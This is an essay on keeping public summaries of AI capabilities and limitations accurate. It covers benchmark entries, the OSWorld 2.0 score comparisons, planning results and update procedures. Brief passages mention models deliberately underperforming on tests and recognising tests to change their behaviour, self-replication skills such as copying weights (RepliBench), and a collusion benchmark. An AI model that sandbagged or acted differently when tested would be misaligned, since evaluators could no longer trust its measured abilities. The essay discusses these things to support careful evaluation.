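| Date tested | Presenting 55% on Cybench as current after another system has reached 93% |
| Score with interval | Announcing a new leader when the gap could be luck |
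| Human baseline | Taking "60% better than experts" to mean nearly perfect |
| Who ran the test | Treating a developer's figure as independently confirmed |
| Known faults | Blaming a system for failing tasks that nobody could pass |
| What the result does not show | Inferring political skill from a forecasting test |
| Review date | Leaving "out of reach" on the list after a system has succeeded |

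The human baseline should include the people's actual score. AISI found that the best models beat biology experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions. It also reports that the experts scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better would score about 61%.

The one-sentence claim should be in the past tense and name the benchmark. "Agents can't complete long computer tasks" becomes false as soon as one agent succeeds, so a better claim is "In June 2026, the best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0", which stays true. Most readers will remember only this sentence, so the editor should write it last and make sure the other fields fully support it.

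### An entry for OSWorld 2.0

Here is the template filled in for the best result at the launch of *OSWorld 2.0*, the test of long computer tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed about a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the best result among seven models |
| Task and success rule | 108 desktop and web workflows, release of 24 June 2026; only full completion counts |
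| System and harness | Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, working from screenshots with Anthropic's computer-use tool; several actions allowed per step, up to 500 steps |
| Date tested | June 2026 |
| Score with interval | 20.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 28% |
| Human baseline | No success rate; median working time about 1.6 hours, from two annotators per task |
| Who ran the test | XLANG Lab and collaborators, who built the benchmark |
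| Known faults | The score doesn't match a whole number of 108 tasks; Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges some of the work and plays the user |
| What the result does not show | Whether the agent could do a professional's job, or whether it stayed within its authorised scope |
| Review date | August 2026, when a newer release of the benchmark was in use |

The paper's main results table gives no interval, so the range above comes from the usual formula, assuming one run per task. The first known fault is small but worth recording. A score of 20.6% matches 22 of 107 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 108 (22 would give 20.4% and 23 would give 21.3%), so one task may be missing from the count. The second fault matters because the judge and the top-scoring agent come from the same company, though the judge determines only about 12% of the total score.

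The warning about professional work is needed because annotators trained in-house produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks, but cost too much to do at scale.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% don't show a rise

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Almost every condition differs between this result and the earlier one, so putting them in one row would misleadingly suggest an increase of 52 points in less than three months.

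| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Full completion | Partial credit |
| Benchmark release | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |
| Tasks | The full set of 108 | A subset that works without internet access |
| Who ran the test | The benchmark's developers | OpenAI |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | The setting with the highest score |

The scoring rule makes the largest known difference. The same Opus 4.8 runs scored 54.8% with partial credit, so the scoring rule alone can account for 34 of the 52 points.

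The remaining 18 points don't measure progress either, because the tasks changed. Suppose the offline subset left out a quarter of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 had averaged 30% partial credit on those. Its average on the rest would be 63%, and nearly half of the 18-point gap would disappear. The true effect could be larger or smaller, or the change in tasks could have narrowed the gap instead.

Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% can't be converted into a full-completion rate. Astra would get the same score by earning 72.6% of the credit on every task and completing none, or by completing 72.6% of the tasks and earning nothing on the rest. Results from June show that the two measures can differ in practice. With batched actions, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the partial credit but completed 13.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9% but completed 18.2%.

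The success-rule field is meant to prevent a mistake that has already appeared in published commentary. In a deployment guide, Tenten interprets Astra's 72.6% to mean that "about one quarter remains unsolved". By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8's 54.8% would mean that 45% of the tasks remained unsolved in June, but it had failed to complete 79% of them.

OpenAI's table does support the narrower claim that Astra did about seven points better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same scoring rule. On the August subset with partial credit, Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. To measure the change since June, someone would have to run Opus 4.8 on the August subset or publish Astra's full-completion rate on the original tasks. Anthropic's later result on OSWorld 2.1 needs its own entry.

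### Which results belong on the list

A list that excluded developers' results would often be months out of date, because developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it. But Stanford HAI notes that some models do worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. A sensible rule is to accept a developer's result if the developer states the benchmark version, scoring rule and harness, to label it as the developer's, and to add an independent result as soon as one exists.

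Editors should be stricter about a developer's figures for its competitors. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, although Astra ran in OpenAI's harness and Opus 5 ran in ARC Prize's Standard harness. OpenAI was more careful in the OSWorld row, where it used a Claude result that the benchmark's developers had reproduced with the official settings. An editor should trace each competitor's figure to whoever ran the test and copy the test conditions from that source.

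A state-of-the-art list should include unreleased systems, because it records what AI can do, which may be more than the public can use. Even a released model can differ from the tested version. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. The public version refuses to write such attacks. The system field should therefore say who can use the tested version. If only the developer has access to a system, nobody else can repeat the test, so an editor should list the result as an unconfirmed claim and keep the best confirmed result as the headline. An announcement without test conditions shouldn't get an entry.

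Entries on hazardous abilities have to inform policymakers without helping attackers. AISI publishes the field, the approximate level of skill and the trend, but withholds the details of high-risk tasks. It says, for example, that in 2025 it tested the first model to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. A public list can do the same, but it should leave out the tasks, the transcripts and any harness settings that made an attack work. These omissions make the entry harder to check, so the editor should say whether anyone outside the testing organisation has seen the evidence.

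An entry of this kind must also distinguish skill from danger. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an ability becomes dangerous when it removes a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. The ability to score well on a chemistry exam may not remove such an obstacle if the hard part for an attacker is obtaining materials. The field for what the result does not show should therefore list, in general terms, the obstacles the test left out, and record whether anyone has measured how much the system helps a particular kind of user get past them.

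## How can a public summary of limitations be kept accurate and current?

An entry whose ten fields were all filled in correctly can still mislead readers six months later. PauseAI says it regularly updates its page comparing AI with humans, and for a while it did. After a version dated December 2023, it published one in March 2024 that included Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced the month before. The version of 16 September 2024 cites OpenAI's o1, released four days earlier. But a copy of the page from 15 January 2026 still has the September 2024 date.

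Neglect is a more likely explanation than spin, because PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development on the grounds that AI is becoming dangerous, and an outdated list of things AI does badly weakens that case. The group may have been working on other things, since Otto announced TakeOverBench, its newer tracker, a week after that copy.

### Five claims, then and now

The heading "Worse than most humans" has six entries. One is about how robots move, and the table checks the other five.

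| Entry | PauseAI's evidence | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Models reason poorly about stacking blocks | Models solve far larger block puzzles | Overtaken for blocks, too vague beyond them |
| Self-replication | Models completed 4 of 12 tasks in a 2023 study | By April 2025 a model had many of the component skills | Overtaken for many of the skills |
| Continual learning | Models don't update their weights during use | Agents learn the rules of new games within a session | True of the usual design, too vague as a comparison with people |
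| Saying "I don't know" | Nearly all models make things up | Some models admit failure more often, but overconfidence is common | Still true, though the comparison with people is untested |
| Passing as human | People took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and real humans 67% | 73% for GPT-4.5 in 2025 | Overtaken for short text chats |

The last entry was the easiest to check because PauseAI gave a system, a number and a human baseline. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a model for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when its instructions described a character to play, and 36% when they didn't. The 54% and the 73% come from different formats, because judges in the older test talked to one partner at a time. In the newer format, anything above 50% means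 that judges picked the model more often than the person.

The self-replication study was already a year old when PauseAI last revised the page. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which tests skills that a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying its weights to another machine. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. That result is now more than 18 months old, so it can't support a claim that current models lack those skills.

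PauseAI's entry on continual learning describes how models work rather than what they can do. A deployed model's weights normally don't change with use, but GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping notes as it played. Whether that counts as learning "worse than most humans" depends on what the system has to learn and how long it has to remember it, and PauseAI specifies neither.

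Models still make things up. Kaddour and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested were badly overconfident. In Liu and colleagues' test of tool search, some models admitted failure much more readily than others. Neither test included people, who are often overconfident too.

### From five blocks to 477

The planning entry has the best-documented history. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests models on small puzzles from a standard domain called Blocksworld. (PlanBench-XL, the test of tool search, is a different benchmark.) The model reads the rules in plain English: it has one hand, can lift one block at a time, and can't lift a block that has another on top. It then sees one solved example and must write a plan for a new arrangement.

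Software translates the plan into a formal language and checks every move, so any plan that reaches the goal passes. In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It needlessly moved the red block to the table first, taking six moves instead of four, but still passed. A separate part of the benchmark requires the shortest plan.

In a 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of 600 puzzles (34%) and an older model, InstructGPT-3, for 41 (7%). Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the puzzles by replacing the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible moves, but a language model that relies on familiar words does worse.

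PauseAI's entry was defensible when PauseAI last revised its page. That same month, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, described o1's results on PlanBench as "a quantum improvement" but still far from saturating the benchmark. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1 was much better than earlier models at generating plans but still made mistakes, and recommended pairing it with software that checks its plans.

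By 2026 the small puzzles were no longer difficult for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of PlanBench's disguised block puzzles without help.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*) set much harder tasks than PlanBench's. Their block puzzles have up to 477 blocks and some need more than 1,000 moves, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, gave the models no tools, and compared the models with planners that had won international competitions.

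| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu, out of 360 tasks, is too small to establish that Gemini is the better planner. But Gemini solved 34 of the 45 block-stacking tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29, so the claim that language models can't plan how to stack blocks is clearly wrong.

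Memory may have helped Gemini somewhat. In its reasoning, it often recognised a disguised domain, including Blocksworld, from its structure. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when those four were disguised.

It is still hard to judge whether models plan badly in general. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 rover-scheduling tasks, while an older planner called LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Those planners need only a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. None of these results compare models with people, and a block puzzle has no hidden information, suppliers or late feedback. An editor should therefore replace PauseAI's single entry with several narrower ones.

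### How quickly lists and benchmarks age

AI Impacts, a research group, last edited its list of AI capabilities on 24 January 2024, and the list was still online in December 2025. Many of its entries are still accurate because they name a system and a year, such as the one reporting that GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Undated entries have become less accurate, such as the one that describes self-driving cars as able to drive with human supervision. The introduction has also become less accurate because it presents the whole list as current.

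The OECD is slower for a different reason. Its experts finalised their ratings in November 2024, but the OECD didn't publish them until June 2025. By then, its team had to explain that reasoning models such as o3 would be left to the next edition. The OECD planned that first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. In June 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page presented a new measure of how exposed different jobs are to AI, but no new ratings. The measure builds on the capability indicators, so if it uses the published ratings, it estimates the exposure of jobs in 2026 from what AI could do in 2024.

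At least one of those ratings now looks doubtful. The OECD rated language models one level below older rule-based programs on problem solving, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched the best such programs at planning. The rating may still be right, since the scale covers more than formal planning, but this result is a good reason to review it.

Heitmann and colleagues avoided part of the problem by opening their summary of AI's limitations with "As of September 2025". A reader in December 2026 can see that the assessment is 15 months old. For each limitation, they also list further evidence that would help show whether AI is overcoming it, which gives a later editor a place to start.

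A list's sources can also disappear. Many researchers looked up the best results on Papers with Code, a site with thousands of leaderboards, until Meta closed it in July 2025. An editor who had only linked to the site would have lost the evidence.

The benchmarks behind these lists also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from a best score of about 5% to saturation in 14 months.

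Claims that one kind of developer lags behind another also go out of date. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 when OpenAI released it in October 2025. Kimi K2.7 Code, which anyone can download, scored 150.1 in June 2026. A statement in autumn 2025 that no downloadable model performed at GPT-5 Pro's level would have stayed true for about eight months.

### Why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can"

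Let $p(s,e)$ be the chance that system $s$ completes a task with elicitation $e$, meaning a particular prompt, harness, set of tools and budget. Let $\theta$ be the success rate that counts as being able to do it. Then

$$\text{AI can do it} \iff \exists\, s, e:\ p(s,e) \ge \theta, \qquad \text{AI cannot} \iff \forall\, s, e:\ p(s,e) < \theta.$$

To support the first claim, a tester needs to find one combination that works. If $\theta$ is very low, one valid success is enough, as long as nobody leaked the answer and the result wasn't a lucky guess. To support the second claim, the tester would have to rule out every system and every way of using it, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

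Even for one system and one prompt, repeated failure proves less than it seems to. If an agent fails $n$ independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can retry hundreds of times and see immediately whether an attempt worked, but it is useless to someone who wants a refund processed. A list of dangerous abilities therefore needs a lower success threshold $\theta$ than a list for employers.

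Entries on what AI systems can do should also state the conditions, because a system with a high success rate can still have weaknesses. PauseAI lists Go among the games at which AI beats every human, but AI Impacts records that in 2022 researchers found strategies people can use to defeat the best Go programs.

Failures can also have causes other than a lack of ability.

| Cause of failure | How a tester can check |
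|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Vary the prompt, reasoning effort, tools and budget |
| A faulty test | Run a known solution through the grader |
| Refusal | Read the transcripts and count refusals separately |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps |

La Malfa and colleagues' results illustrate the first two. GPT-5.4 solved 33% of the disguised block puzzles without help and all of them with a classical planner attached. Its unaided average across four PlanBench domains was about 28%, compared with 77% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 is worse at planning. It may have run with less reasoning, or its answers may have suited the grader less well, since a language model judged each plan by comparing it with a reference plan.

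The planner did the searching in that set-up, so the 100% result doesn't measure the model's own planning. It does disprove the claim that a system built on GPT-5.4 can't solve these puzzles. The 33% result doesn't establish even the narrower claim that the model can't solve them alone.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest of the four to rule out. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that some models in laboratory studies and developers' own evaluations can recognise a test and change their behaviour, though they consider the practical implications unclear. There is little reason to suspect deliberate underperformance on an ordinary office task, but when the task tests a dangerous ability, an editor should ask whether the tester checked for it.

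### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over a claimed limitation began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models started to reason less, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Many news reports concluded that AI can't reason.

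Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he drafted with Claude Opus. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand, but it raised three serious objections.

His first objection was that the models ran out of tokens. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last column shows the chance of a perfect answer from a model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

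| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | About 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 330,000 | Practically zero |

By this estimate, the limit makes the puzzle impossible with 13 or more disks, or with 12 or more if the model also writes out all the moves while reasoning. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, so lack of space can't be the main explanation. Small uncorrected errors explain more of the collapse, though a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would still have solved ten disks about a third of the time.

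Lawsen's second objection was correct. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. The Apple researchers counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles as failures of reasoning. This was a clear fault in the test, but it doesn't explain all the failures, because the models also failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

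For his third objection, Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they mostly succeeded. That shows the models could produce the method, but it also changes the task, because such programs are common online and writing one doesn't require a model to carry out thousands of steps correctly.

Apple's result now supports only the claim that certain models in 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions to some puzzles without tools. That was useful to know, but only briefly. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The plan was for an elevator task and may have been more repetitive, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 could solve the tower puzzle. But it does mean that the Apple paper is no longer good evidence that current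 models can't carry out a thousand steps in order.

### Wording a limitation

A limitation claim should name the system, the effort that went into getting a good result, and the date. This form of words covers all three:

> In [month and year], [system], with [tools, reasoning effort and budget], completed [number] of [number] [tasks]. The testers also tried [other prompts, harnesses or training]. As of [date], we know of no better result.

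For planning, an editor could write: "In tests reported in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 rover-scheduling tasks without tools and on default settings, while a classical planner solved 34. The testers used one style of prompt."

The wording should match the evidence. If nobody has run a proper test, the editor can write "no published test shows that AI can do this". After one test, the editor can write "the best system failed". If the system kept failing after the testers tried several harnesses and more computing power, the editor can say so, but testing alone can't support a stronger claim. "Cannot" is safe only where there is a proof that the task is impossible, as with the six pairs and the boat, or where the system lacks something the task requires, such as a body.

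### Four ways to keep a list up to date

The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began as an annual publication. Its chair and lead writers found that a year was too long between reports, so they added short Key Updates. In the months between the first report and the first update, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, according to Bengio and colleagues. With this arrangement, the full report stays stable enough to cite and the updates cover only what has changed. But it takes a large team, and claims about agents can go out of date even in the few months between updates.

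Medicine has a more systematic method, the living systematic review, in which researchers repeat a fixed search on a schedule, often monthly, and add every new trial that meets criteria they set in advance. They reserve this for questions where the answer affects decisions, the evidence is still uncertain and new trials are likely. Editors of a list of AI limitations can use the same kind of fixed search and criteria, which make it harder to notice only convenient results. But they can't pool results across different AI systems the way reviewers pool old and new trials of the same drug. An average of GPT-4's planning score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's wouldn't describe either system.

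The method that takes the least effort comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work. He suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI nearly manages but definitely still fails, and trying them again whenever a model changes (quoted in Willison, 2024). His example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying mystery for the reader to solve. Near-misses are the right tasks to watch because AI will succeed at them first. Mollick intended the list for private use, though, and a public one needs a written rule for what counts as success, or the editor's standards will drift between attempts.

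Automatic feeds are the fastest way to keep a summary current. On one day in April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed five new benchmarks, including one that tests whether models collude, and named the leader on each. Such a feed is useful for alerting people to new benchmarks, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

Feeds can also introduce false results. AI Stats credits DeepSeek OCR 2 with 97.1% on one benchmark, but according to a note, the software inferred the match from the name of another model, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp. Judging by its name, the OCR model is for reading text in images, and nothing in the entry indicates that anyone ran it on that test. A feed should therefore alert an editor and never automatically publish a limitation or mark one as resolved.

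### A procedure for a small organisation

Most of the work can wait until something happens.

| Event | What the editor does |
|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a new model | Retests the near-misses and checks the entries it is likely to affect within two weeks |
| Someone reports a success at a task the list describes as out of reach | Checks the run and the grader, then changes the entry |
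| A benchmark changes, saturates or fails an audit | Keeps the old figure with its version number and looks for a better test |
| An entry reaches its expiry date | Reviews it, or lets the page mark it "not reviewed since" that date |
| A reader reports an error | Replies in public and records any correction |

The expiry date matters most because it is the only safeguard that still works when everyone stops paying attention. How soon a claim expires should depend on how fast its subject changes. If time horizons double every four months, a published horizon is too short by a factor of 1.7 after three months and by a factor of 16 after 16 months, which was the age of PauseAI's page in the January copy. Three months is a sensible limit for claims about agents. Claims about the basic design of models, such as the one about fixed weights, could last a year.

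One named person should be responsible for the list, with a deputy who can edit it. The editor should keep every version online so that readers can see what the list contained on a given day and which entries turned out wrong. Sources also change, so an editor who copies a summary of a paper without checking the paper's current version can publish an error. For example, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as having reached parity with LAMA on tasks with up to 477 blocks. In the version of Corrêa and colleagues' paper that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 solves 205 tasks and LAMA solves 204, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solves only 161.

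Keeping a list of 30 entries current might take an editor roughly 87 hours a year. Reviewing each entry for half an hour every three months takes 60 hours. If eight important models come out in a year, and each requires checking ten entries for 20 minutes apiece, that adds about 27 hours. Running ten near-miss tasks five times on each new model would cost about $800 a year, at the $2 or so per run that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid. This assumes that software can grade the runs. If a person has to spend five minutes grading each of the 400 runs, that adds another 33 hours.

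A volunteer with half a day a month has about 48 hours a year. At three hours per entry, that covers 16 entries, with no time left for retesting. Sixteen current entries would serve readers better than 30 outdated ones, so a small organisation should cut its list to what it can maintain and link to larger trackers for the rest. If it can't manage that, it can stop updating the page, remove the promise of regular updates, and put "This page describes AI as of September 2024" at the top.
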